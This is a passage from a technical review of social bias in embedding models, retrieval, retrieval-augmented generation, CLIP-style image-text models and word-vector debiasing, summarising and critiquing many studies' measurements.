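Ada-002 has the smallest score gap but the largest displacement, most likely because its scores are close together. The number of places a document moves is roughly the change in its score multiplied by the number of documents per unit of similarity. Each crime query ranks 100 texts. If one model's scores were spread evenly over a range of 0.06, a shift of 0.0043 would move a text about 7 places. If another model's scores were spread evenly over a range of 0.5, a shift of 0.018 would move it fewer than 4. These ranges are invented, because Dutta doesn't report the real ones, but they show why raw score gaps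 from different models can't be compared.

If "Black" raises the score of one report and lowers that of another, the changes cancel in the average score but add up in the displacement. All five versions of a report also compete in the same list, so a report can lose places to its own copies. A real database would contain only one version. Jouanneau and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking one version at a time against a fixed background.

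Dutta calls ada-002 the best choice for an agency that mainly wants to reduce bias, but its displacement makes that hard to defend. The main recommendation, to replace all-MiniLM with text-embedding-3-small, is easier to defend. The switch cuts the score gap by 67% and the displacement by 71%, although someone would still need to confirm the benefit on real police reports.

### Rerankers after the first cut

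A reranker can sometimes correct for bias in the retrieval stage. Suppose retrieval scores reflect true suitability perfectly, except that group B's are 0.5 standard deviations too low compared with group A's. To make a shortlist of the top 10%, a member of group B must be 1.57 standard deviations above average in true suitability, while a member of group A needs to be only 1.07 above. But the best 1% of all applicants are at least 2.33 standard deviations above average, so they all make the shortlist. An accurate reranker that picks this 1% would choose equally from both groups. If the retrieval stage had kept only the top 1%, the reranker could not have recovered the candidates it wrongly excluded. This is a best case, since real retrieval scores contain much more error, but it is a good reason to use long shortlists.

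Existing rerankers don't seem to make such corrections. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) tested six rerankers on Wikipedia searches. Three of the six write out their reasoning before they rank. The paper's fairness score compares how prominently groups appear in the top ten results with a target based on the relevant articles and the world population. The score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

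For one set of embedding results, the best reranker raised the relevance score from 0.311 to 0.726, while the fairness score fell from 0.347 to 0.338. Across all models, fairness stayed between 0.33 and 0.35, whether or not the model reasoned. Samuel and colleagues conclude that rerankers preserve the fairness of the list they receive. But their equivalence test allowed differences of up to 0.05, which is more than the whole observed range. With only ten places to represent many groups, the score may also have been unable to change much.

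Tests of language models as screeners can similarly miss bias when the models reject no one. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that models could still infer applicants' ethnic background from résumés without identifying details. The study found no detectable effect on screening, and suitability scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. But most of the models shortlisted everyone, so their selection rates couldn't differ between groups.

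### Generated answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, the bias of the search results meets the bias of the language model that reads them. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, asked questions that either a man or a woman could answer, such as who is a famous athlete known for breaking records. Their score is the share of answers that name a woman minus the share that name a man, so −1 means all men. They applied the same measure to the documents that the embedding model retrieved, and describe the relationship as

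R = s × E + L + ε

Here R is the bias of the final answers, E the bias of the retrieved documents, L the bias of the language model without documents, and ε an error term. The sensitivity s measures how strongly the documents influence the answers.

To test this, they retrained a small embedding model to favour men or women to different degrees and connected 20 versions to each of six language models. The bias of the answers rose almost linearly with the bias of the documents. Answers were still biased when the embedding model was neutral, because the language models themselves favoured men. With Llama 8B, for example, the answers were balanced only when the embedding model favoured women by 0.38. Correcting for the bias in this way reduced search accuracy only slightly, but the right amount of correction varied with the language model and the topic. The language models were less sensitive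 to the documents on political questions.

Retrieval can also reduce bias without any deliberate correction. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, gave Llama-3-8B sentences with a missing word and two options, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. For each sentence, the bias score is

max(0, log P(stereotype) − log P(alternative))

The average score was 2.72 without documents. It fell to 2.33 with five passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and to 2.31 with five from the web. For a single sentence, a score of 2.72 means the stereotyped word is about 15 times as likely as the alternative, and 2.31 means it is about 10 times as likely. The score fell for nine of the ten kinds of bias but rose for socioeconomic status. Two other tests, based on longer generated text, also showed less bias after retrieval.

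Parihar and Cheng suggest that varied documents counteract the model's stereotypes. This fits Kim and colleagues' political results, in which Llama 8B's liberal lean fell from −0.85 to −0.50 when it was given documents with a lean of −0.43. Retrieval seems to move answers closer to the documents' position, which helps when the documents are less biased than the model. But the stereotype score can also fall because extra text makes the model less certain of either word, since the score counts only preferences for the stereotype and sets the opposite preference to zero. Adding irrelevant passages of the same length would help to separate the two explanations.

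The benefit did not appear in every case. On the same sentences, the score of another model, Mistral-7B, rose from 1.41 to 1.47 with the Wikipedia passages and to 1.56 with the web passages. When Llama had to reason step by step before answering, its score with retrieved passages rose to 3.41 and 3.53, compared with 2.72 without any documents.

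## Preferences for certain styles, languages and familiar answers

A search system can also put people at a disadvantage when the text contains no name, pronoun or racial word. Embeddings reflect writing style, language and how familiar the content is, and any of these can cause a relevant document to rank low. Whether that harms a social group depends on who writes in the disfavoured way, and few studies test this.

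### Formal and informal writing

*Writing Style Matters* (2025) took Wikipedia passages that answer real Google questions and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one in nine styles, including formal and concise, clear and simple, informal with emojis and slang, and emotive with metaphors. Nine embedding models and BM25, a standard keyword search, then each ranked the ten versions of a passage by similarity to the question. If style made no difference, every version would have an average rank of 5.5.

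Among the versions about as long as the original, most of the newer models liked the informal one least. Among the longer ones, they ranked the friendly and the emotive versions lowest. The paper's unfairness score is

(highest average rank − lowest average rank) × standard deviation of the average ranks

The score is zero if all versions do equally well and about 26 if they always rank in the same order. The embedding model gte-Qwen2-7B scored 19.3, SFR-Embedding-2 16.1 and BM25 1.1. Another model built on the same language model as SFR-Embedding-2, but trained with a different method, scored much lower, so the further training seems to matter more than the underlying language model.

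Some of this preference may be justified. Anecdotes and metaphors add material that doesn't answer the question, which should lower the similarity. The models may also favour the originals because their training data included so much Wikipedia text. People who write informally could lose visibility, but the experiment ranked texts rewritten by GPT-4o and did not measure the effect on any author or social group.

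When the question was informal, most models ranked the informal passage highest, so someone who asks casually may see fewer formal sources. Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) found in *Out of Style* that informal questions can also make the answer harder to find. They had a language model rewrite questions from MS MARCO, a collection of Bing searches with passages that people marked as relevant. Recall in the top five results fell by 40% with the older embedding model Contriever, from about 0.25 to 0.15, and by 16% with a newer model. Across all their datasets, typing errors cut recall by 18.5% on average, and extra politeness by 6.5%.

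The informal rewrites were also almost 14 word pieces longer on average, with additions such as "I'm kinda curious!", so padding may explain part of the loss. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) varied casual wording and padding separately in questions to an email assistant. Casual wording lowered answer accuracy by one point, which was not significant. Padding cut a keyword search's recall by 28 points but hardly affected a newer search model.

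### Dialect

Dialect tests more directly whether a preference for certain styles becomes a preference for certain social groups. In the health searches by Tang and colleagues, the system had to find the right reply among 112,165 doctors' answers. Their score is the average of 1/rank, so a search loses 0.5 when the right reply drops from first to second place, but only 0.009 when it drops from tenth to eleventh.

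The study compared questions in African American Language and mainstream English in three ways. The first compared 4,999 mainstream English questions with versions that software had rewritten into African American Language, keeping the content the same. The second compared 647 real questions that a classifier labelled as African American Language with 659 labelled as mainstream English. The third compared the same 647 questions with GPT-5-mini's translations of them into mainstream English.

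| Model | Loss after rewriting into dialect | Gap between real questions | Gain from translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 (not significant) | 0.032 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |

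The losses in the first column are probably too high, because the software made mistakes that no speaker would make. It turned "I have a problem with my gum" into "She have a problem with for me gum". The real questions don't have these errors, but they come from different patients with different complaints. Words such as "periods" and "baby" were more common in the questions in African American Language.

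Translation helps to separate the effects of wording and topic. It improved the results of the first three systems, which suggests that the wording itself had made results worse for these patients. It made no difference to the last three, so their gaps on real questions probably come mostly from the topics, unless the translations lost medical details. In their appendix, Tang and colleagues report a penalty of at most 0.015 for real dialect in these three models, yet they conclude that dialect by itself causes the disparity. The study inferred dialect from the text, and it measured the rank of one answer, which shows a difference in search quality but not in health.

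Other evidence also points to small effects in the search itself. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared tweets in African American English with human rewrites in standard English. The text embedding model EmbeddingGemma gave these pairs an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. For five dialects produced by rules, the average was above 0.98, but Yang did not test whether the remaining differences change rankings.

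Chen and colleagues used rules to convert their email questions into Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and Black South African English. On average, the answers became 3.0 points less accurate, but the search found the right email only 0.9 points less often. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore happened after the search, when the language model read the email and wrote the answer.

### Language and position in long documents

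A single vector for a long document may represent some parts better than others. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles in every possible order to make long documents, so that each article appeared in every position. They calculated the cosine between each document's vector and the vector of each of its articles embedded alone.

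In both multilingual models tested, the document's vector was most similar to whichever article came first and usually least similar to the second and third. The first article's advantage was smaller in English and Chinese than in German, Italian, Korean and Hindi. When a document mixed languages, English articles remained well represented even in later positions, while German ones did not.

One of the models, mGTE, represents a whole document with the vector of a special start marker. Attention weights determine how much each word piece in the text contributes to this vector. Schuhmacher and colleagues found that the first 128 word pieces received the most weight. Their correction divides the text into blocks of 128 word pieces and gives every block the same total weight. If three blocks have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the correction changes each to one third. A word piece with half of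 the first block's weight still has half of it, so its own weight drops from 0.25 to 0.17.

The correction spreads the similarity more evenly and requires a second pass through the model but no retraining. But the attention weights only partly matched the bias. The other model, jina-v3, averages the vectors of all word pieces and still favours the first article, so the start marker can't fully explain the bias.

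If a newspaper archive embeds whole pages, articles further down the page could be hard to find. Embedding each article separately would avoid this, provided the software can tell where each one ends. A bilingual document could also be hard to find with a search that matches its Hindi half. The experiment compared vectors, so any disadvantage to speakers of a particular language is an inference.

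### Currencies and origin

A currency can suggest where a person lives without any mention of nationality. *Uncovering Currency Bias and Syntax Gap in Text Embedding Models* (Sudevan, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that some currencies lie disproportionately close to descriptions of risk or poverty. The models also fail to align a currency's name, symbol and abbreviation, so "rupee", "₹" and "INR" may not be interchangeable in a search. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) reports that the names of people, places and organisations also distort the similarity between texts, and proposes anonymising the texts first.

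When Sudevan and colleagues swapped one currency for another, some predictions of whether a borrower would default changed. People who earn or borrow in the affected currencies could therefore be at a disadvantage. But predictions can change in either direction, and a changed prediction in a test doesn't mean a lender would refuse a loan. To show a disadvantage, a study would have to count how often each currency leads to a worse prediction and convert the amounts, since a debt of 50,000 yen is much smaller than one of 50,000 dollars.

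### Answers the model already knows

Embedding models built on language models inherit knowledge of facts, and this can affect which passages they retrieve. For a question about the most popular programming language, a model may favour passages that name the language it already associates with the question. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested this with pairs of sentences that differ only in the answer. For each pair, they calculated how strongly the model expected the standard answer:

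x = log p(standard answer) − log p(alternative answer)

The probabilities come from the model's own word predictions, before it processes either sentence. Across eight retrieval models, with 1,000 pairs each, the correlation between x and the standard answer's lead in search score ranged from 0.21 to 0.52, so x accounted for between 4% and 27% of the variation in that lead.

In this test, the alternative answer was usually false, so favouring the standard answer usually meant favouring the correct one. Two further results suggest that the models do not favour familiar answers only because they are correct. In one, the sentence with the familiar answer described the wrong relation, such as where someone worked when the question was about where they were born, yet the correlations were still positive, at 0.13 to 0.30. In the other, all the answers were correct, and every model still favoured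 the familiar one.

Avigad and colleagues expect the effect to grow as models learn more facts. Their results for two sizes of Qwen3 don't clearly support this, since the larger model had a lower correlation than the smaller one in the main test (0.47 against 0.52) and almost the same correlation when the relation was wrong. The effect is likely to disadvantage correct answers that are rare or new, such as a recent treatment or a little-known supplier, and the people behind them. The study measured scores for short artificial sentences and did not test whether anyone lost readers or customers.

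### Machine-written text

Several studies have found that embedding search ranks text by language models above human text with the same content. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, examined when this preference appears. They mixed human passages with rewrites by the language model Llama 2 and scored how well each search model ranked the two kinds. Their measure is

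100 × (human score − machine score) / average of the two scores

(The paper prints the sum as the denominator, but its figures match the average.) Positive values indicate a preference for human text. The table shows results for the top-ranked passage before and after training on MS MARCO.

| Model | Scientific claims, before | Scientific claims, after | Google questions, before | Google questions, after |
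|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |

The Contriever result is more convincing than the E5 result, because the training seems to have made E5 worse at retrieval in general. Its score for human passages on the Google questions fell from 33.2 to 11.2.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. Five models trained mainly on relevance labels, such as those in MS MARCO, favoured machine text on all 14 datasets. General-purpose embedding models gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues then used MS MARCO to train three models that had not been trained on such labels before. The preference moved towards machine text in 34 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset. In the other eight, an existing preference for machine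 text became weaker. Training on these labels therefore seems to pull models towards a mild preference for machine text, whatever their initial preference.

One possible explanation for embedding models' preference for machine-written text is that the passages people mark as relevant differ from other passages in style as well as content. They tend to be more fluent, and machine text tends to be more fluent too. Through contrastive training, a model can therefore learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance. In the embedding space, the average shift from irrelevant to relevant passages points in a similar direction to the shift from human to machine text.

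However, fluency explains little when measured as perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict the text well. Huang and colleagues found that the correlation between perplexity and the search scores was no stronger than −0.033. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the search models' own encoders and found that it agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance. The broader stylistic explanation has better support, because two corrections based on it reduced the preference. One balances the style of matching and non-matching passages during training, and the other removes the shared direction from the finished vectors.

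People who write without a language model could lose readers to those who use one, although neither study measured readership. The risk depends on the search model. In *Writing Style Matters*, the newer general-purpose models ranked the human original above GPT-4o's default rewrite. But Xion and Nejdl found that training search models on machine-written passages produces a strong preference for such passages, so the risk could grow as developers train on more generated text.

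## Images and words in one space

Image-text models learn from captions on the web which words go with which pictures, and therefore also which words go with which faces.

### How captions attach words to faces

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, made this approach popular. One encoder turns an image into a vector, and another turns a caption into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images. As *A Visual Tour Of Current Challenges In Multimodal Language Models* (2022) explains, training raises the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers it between the image and other captions. For image i in a batch of pairs, the penalty is

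−log( e^(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_ij/τ) )

where s_ij is the cosine between image i and caption j, and τ is a small constant. Each caption has a corresponding penalty. With only two captions to choose from, this is the contrastive penalty that developers use for text embedding models.

To classify a picture, one writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a doctor", and picks the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine with the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples. To get probabilities, the software typically multiplies each cosine by 100, raises e to that power, and divides by the total for all labels. A small difference between cosines can therefore look like a confident classification. With two labels, a difference of 0.01 gives probabilities of 73% and 27%, and a difference of 0.03 gives 95% and 5%.

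The penalty applies to the whole picture, both the people and their surroundings. If captions about crime accompany pictures of men more often than pictures of women, a man's face helps identify the right caption, so training moves pictures of men towards crime words. A plain portrait of a man can then lie closer to those words, even though it shows no crime.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, looked for such patterns in a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, which researchers use to train versions of CLIP. Their software found 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to classify, and labelled their apparent gender and race. In images whose captions contained one of 63 crime words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole collection. The share was 51% higher for people labelled Black and 206%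 higher for those labelled Middle Eastern, but 22% lower for those labelled White or East Asian.

### Association tests on pictures

Pictures can carry social associations even without captions. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested two models trained on 1.2 million unlabelled web images. iGPT predicts the next pixel much as a language model predicts the next word, while SimCLRv2 learns to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same picture. They used WEAT with images in place of words, taking most of the images from the psychologists' own tests or from Google Image Search.

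In 8 of 15 tests, at least one model matched the human result. The table shows some of the effect sizes, with an asterisk where p was below 0.05.

| Target images | Attribute images | Images per target group | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 | 1.69* |
| Men, women | Career, family | 40 | 0.62* | 0.74* |
| Men, women | Science, liberal arts | 40 | 0.44* | −0.10 |
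| White, Black people | Tools, weapons | 6 | 0.86 | 1.38* |
| Light, dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | 7 | 1.26* | −0.19 |
| Thin, fat people | Pleasant, unpleasant | 10 | 1.67* | −0.30 |
| European, African Americans | Pleasant, unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 | −0.57 |

The eight matches include two versions of the weapons test. Steed and Caliskan attribute the seven failures to small image sets, of four to nine images per group. That is plausible, although the weapons and skin-tone tests reached significance with six or seven. The choice of pictures clearly matters. The effect in the last row tends in the opposite direction from the human result, but with a new set of 40 pictures per group, iGPT associated White people with pleasant images (effect size 1.16).

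Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) applied association tests to CLIP in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*. They used 597 standardised portraits of people recruited in the United States, who had stated their own race. Positive numbers mean the words were closer to the White faces.

| Words or caption | White and Asian | White and Black | White and Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We" words rather than "they" words | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
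| Someone who is patriotic | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| An immigrant to America | −1.19 | −0.22 | −1.41 |
| Someone who treats all races equally | −1.31 | −1.96 | −0.37 |

All the results except −0.01 were significant. These tests approach American identity indirectly, through belonging, patriotism and birthplace. To test it directly, Wolfe and Caliskan asked BLIP, a model that can also answer questions about pictures, whether the person shown was an American. The answer was yes for 96.7% of White people, 68.5% of Black people, 61.1% of Latino people and 2.8% of Asian people. These answers came from a text-generating component, so they don't measure distances in the embedding space.

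CLIP also treats White people as the default. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) used it to label images of people with either "a photo of a person" or a label that names a race. CLIP assigned the "person" label to 47.9% of White people and to at most 5.0% of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian or Latino people.

To test image search, Wolfe and Caliskan ranked 432 of the portraits, 108 from each group, by their similarity to "a photo of someone who lives in" each US state, and kept the closest 108 for each state. With CLIP, the share of Black faces among these correlated at 0.90 with the Black share of the state's population. White faces were underrepresented relative to the census, which Wolfe and Caliskan attribute partly to biases in how people describe places. But a random selection from this pool would average 25% from each group, so the pool's makeup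 probably explains part of the gap.

### Harmful labels and larger datasets

In OpenAI's original tests, CLIP gave about 14% of images of Black people a non-human label, such as "animal" or "gorilla". *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) examined whether more training data changes how often CLIP gives people harmful labels. It compared versions of CLIP with the same architecture, trained on either LAION-400M or a collection of 2 billion image-text pairs. Each model labelled the same 597 portraits, choosing from "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows the percentage labelled "criminal" by a smaller model (ViT-B-32) and a larger one (ViT-L-14).

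| Group | Smaller model, 400M | Smaller model, 2B | Larger model, 400M | Larger model, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99.5 | 79.6 | 12.4 | 77.4 |
| Latino men | 98.1 | 51.0 | 1.9 | 71.2 |
| White men | 89.3 | 33.3 | 8.1 | 61.3 |
| Asian men | 88.9 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 28.9 |
| Black women | 81.5 | 8.2 | 21.2 | 41.4 |
| White women | 9.4 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 23.3 |

More data increased the "criminal" labels in the larger model and reduced them in the smaller one. The increases for Black and Latino men were 65 and 69 percentage points, which the paper's summary gives as percentages.

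The increase for Black men was mostly a switch between two harmful labels. In the larger model, "suspicious person" fell by about as much as "criminal" rose, and "human being" changed by only about one point. For White women, by contrast, "human being" fell by 56 points.

The list of labels also influences the result. "Human being" is an unusual caption for a portrait, and the list offers no "man" or "woman". Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or a different caption template could easily reverse the findings. The portraits show neutral faces against a plain background, so they may resemble police photographs, which could help explain why the smaller model labelled even most White men as criminals. The differences between groups are more informative than the overall rate of criminal labels, because everyone was photographed in the same pose and grey T-shirt. In a search for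 "criminal", a similarity to the word that all the portraits shared equally would not affect how they ranked against each other, but the differences between groups would.

*Into the LAION's Den* found that hateful content rose by nearly 12% from LAION-400M to the larger, later dataset. The curators used CLIP to filter both datasets. For LAION-400M, they kept only image-text pairs whose CLIP embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, and they lowered this threshold to 0.28 for the later release. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) raises the concern that such filtering favours stereotyped content, which would pass an old model's associations on to new ones.

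### What newer measurements add

Earlier studies could compare a model with labour statistics but not with a full count of its training images. Girrbach and colleagues made the comparison with training images for 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the images that had it in the caption and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then checked whether the word's CLIP vector lay closer to pictures of women or of men.

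The shares accounted for between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender associations, depending on the test pictures. The pattern held across 12 versions of CLIP, although the link was weaker with a second word list. Simple co-occurrence therefore explains well which words CLIP associates with which gender. The remaining variation may come from indirect associations, measurement error or the model itself. The figures don't rule out amplification, because a model that doubled every association would fit the data equally well.

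The results for race were inconclusive because too few images of non-white people matched the categories. The crime figures therefore show that the captions are imbalanced, but not how much of that imbalance CLIP learns.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) also links the bias of image-text encoders to their training data. This research has improved the explanation of that bias since 2022, but it doesn't show that encoders have become less biased. The versions of CLIP that Girrbach and colleagues tested were trained on a dataset published in 2021. Their results may not apply to newer models with a single encoder, such as Gemini Embedding 2.

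### How a text vector steers an image generator

An image generator of the diffusion type starts with random noise and removes a little at each step. At every step, a network predicts the noise, using vectors that a text encoder has made from the prompt. The early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, take their text encoder from CLIP. To strengthen the prompt's influence, the software makes a second prediction with an empty prompt and combines the two:

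noise = (1 + w) × (prediction with prompt) − w × (prediction with empty prompt)

If the two predictions for one value are 0.5 and 0.4, then w = 2 gives 0.7. The formula exaggerates any difference the prompt makes, which may include the gender of the person in the image.

Girrbach and colleagues generated 742,000 images with two versions of Stable Diffusion. The share of women in a category's LAION-400M images accounted for 64% of the variation in one version's output and 63% in the other's, about as much as for CLIP.

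### Ordinary prompts that skew the output

Tests of image generators often use short prompts about occupations. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, searched automatically for more detailed prompts that sound natural and don't mention gender or race, but still skew the pictures. A language model writes the prompt piece by piece. At each step, the method keeps the ten best of 100 candidate texts, scored by

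log P(prompt) + λ × log P(attribute)

The first term rewards natural language. The second rewards prompts likely to produce an image of, for example, a man, as judged by a small classifier applied to the generator's internal activations. This second term is averaged over ten noise patterns so that a single chance result doesn't determine the score.

Plitsis and colleagues removed prompts that revealed the gender, generated ten images for each remaining prompt, and used another classifier to label the people's gender. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two versions that other researchers had modified to reduce bias, one by retraining the text encoder and the other by adjusting the generator's activations. The table gives the percentage of images that show the gender listed in its second column.

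| Prompts | Gender counted | Original | Retrained text encoder | Adjusted generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Men | 53 | 49 | 31 |
| Language model | Men | 69 | 59 | 44 |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | Men | 85 | 73 | 46 |
| Search for men (λ = 100) | Men | 91 | 76 | 67 |
| Language model told to favour women subtly | Women | 46 | 41 | 65 |
| Search for women (λ = 100) | Women | 66 | 42 | 71 |

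The 53% in the first row is close to even only because occupations that lean towards men and occupations that lean towards women cancel out. Small additions to a prompt could change the result considerably. "Artist" produced 58% men on its own and 79% with "focusing intently", while adding "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women.

Some of the discoveries are less hidden than the paper's title suggests, since the prompts themselves hint at gender. One describes an engineer in "a red dress", and another example contains the pronoun "her". Because the search selects prompts that produce skew, its percentages don't measure how often ordinary users get skewed pictures.

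The search didn't always beat a simpler method. When a language model was just told to subtly favour men, its prompts produced 81% men with the newer generator Flux and 79% with Stable Diffusion 3.5, also a newer generator. The search reached at most 68% and 71%. However, limited computing power had forced Plitsis and colleagues to use one noise pattern instead of ten. The search's prompts may still be useful for training. The version with the retrained text encoder produced 47% men on these prompts after further training on them, compared with 71% after the same amount of training on standard occupation prompts.

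### Separating the encoder from the generator

An image generator can learn stereotypes without a text encoder. Steed and Caliskan gave iGPT ten artificial faces, cropped below the neck, and had it complete each picture eight times. It added a bikini or low-cut top in 52.5% of the completed pictures of women, and a suit or other career clothing in 42.5% of those of men. Ten faces are a small sample, but no prompt or caption could have caused the difference.

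An encoder can also guide an image generator that doesn't process text. Wolfe and Caliskan used CLIP in this way to change portraits step by step, increasing their cosine similarity to "an American person". Skin became up to 35% brighter in portraits of Black people and up to 15.7% brighter in those of White people, so race may explain only part of the effect.

In Stable Diffusion, changing either the text encoder or the image generator can reduce racial bias. On occupation prompts written by humans, 77% of the people generated by the original model were White. Retraining the text encoder reduced this to 28%, close to an equal share among the four racial categories, and adjusting the generator reduced it to 46%. But a correction that works in the encoder doesn't prove that the bias began there. A cleaner test would connect the same generator to encoders with known differences in bias, as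 Kim and colleagues did with embedding models and chatbots.

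## Removing a gender direction and what stays behind

An occupation's gender association appears as a projection on the gender direction, so an obvious remedy is to subtract that projection. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed how to do this without retraining the vectors. Later researchers agree that this removes the projections, but disagree about how much gender information remains in the vectors.

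### Finding and subtracting the direction

A single word pair gives an unreliable direction. "Man", for example, can also mean humanity, and it can be a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The gender direction g is the vector of length 1 that maximises

(d₁ · g)² + (d₂ · g)² + … + (d₁₀ · g)²

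where d₁ to d₁₀ are the ten differences. This is their first principal component, the direction that accounts for more of their variation than any other.

The next step, neutralising, applies to words that should carry no gender. It subtracts the word's projection and rescales the result to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

The last step, equalising, applies to pairs such as "he" and "she" or "grandmother" and "grandfather". Let ν be the average of the pair's two vectors, minus that average's projection on g. The two words then get the vectors

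ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

The pair now differs only along g. A neutralised word w has no projection on g, so its dot product with each word in the pair is w · ν, making it equally close to both. Before equalising, "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". Equalising also removes useful distinctions, such as the use of "grandfather", but not "grandmother", as a verb meaning to exempt something from a new rule.

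To decide which words to neutralise, Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gender-specific words, trained a classifier to find more, and treated everything else as neutral. The classifier's F1 score was only 0.63. Its errors included counting "blondes" as gender-specific, according to *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues, 2020).

To test the method, known as hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program find 150 word pairs that differ in roughly the same way as "she" and "he". The pairs included queen–king, but also sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. Ten crowd workers judged each pair. At least half of them saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the pairs before debiasing and in 6% afterwards, while the number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. Debiasing also changed the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to…" from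 "nurse" to "physician".

The analogies exaggerate the original problem. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed the rule that an answer can't repeat a word from the question. "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" then gave "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker". The 150 pairs also had to consist of two different words, so doctor–doctor could never appear. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate of how biased the vectors were. The drop to 6% is more informative because the same procedure produced both figures.

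### Confining gender to one coordinate

In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained new vectors instead of repairing old ones. Their method, GN-GloVe, adds two terms to GloVe's loss. One pushes words that are male or female by definition towards opposite ends of the last coordinate. The other penalises neutral words whose remaining coordinates have any projection on a gender direction, which the program re-estimates on each pass through the data. Users can then drop the last coordinate or keep it for tasks that need gender.

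The average projection of occupation words onto the gender direction was 0.080 in standard GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. But GN-GloVe was best at identifying legitimate gender pairs. Given four word pairs, it ranked one like waiter–waitress as the best match for he–she 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for hard debiasing and 80.2% for standard GloVe.

Both methods also affected the performance of a coreference resolution system. With standard GloVe, its F1 score was 30.2 points higher on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. Hard debiasing reduced the gap to 15.7 points, and GN-GloVe reduced it to 20.5, or 16.1 without its last coordinate. Subtracting a direction can therefore make a system's performance less unequal, at least in a task that directly links jobs to pronouns.

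### Equally close to "he" and "she", but still in two clusters

In the toy space, the gender direction is the first coordinate. Neutralising the occupations means setting it to zero and rescaling.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| receptionist | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| captain | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −1) |
| engineer | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, −1) |

Every occupation now has a cosine of 0 with both "he" and "she". But nurse and receptionist, whose cosine was 0.96, now coincide, and both are exactly opposite captain and engineer. K-means would find the same two clusters as before, and anyone who knew that nurse used to lean towards "she" could guess that receptionist did too.

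The toy space exaggerates the effect because only one coordinate is left. In real vectors, the clusters survive because the gender direction contributes so little to most similarities. The dot product of two words splits into two parts:

w · v = (the part without g) + (w · g)(v · g)

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that 327 occupations in the Google News vectors had an average absolute projection of 0.08 onto the gender direction. If two occupations each have a projection of that size on the same side, neutralising them removes only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 from their dot product before rescaling, so most words keep most of their neighbours.

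In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender information remains. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, took the 500 words that originally leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", and used k-means to divide them into two clusters. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the original lean of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate in both tests.

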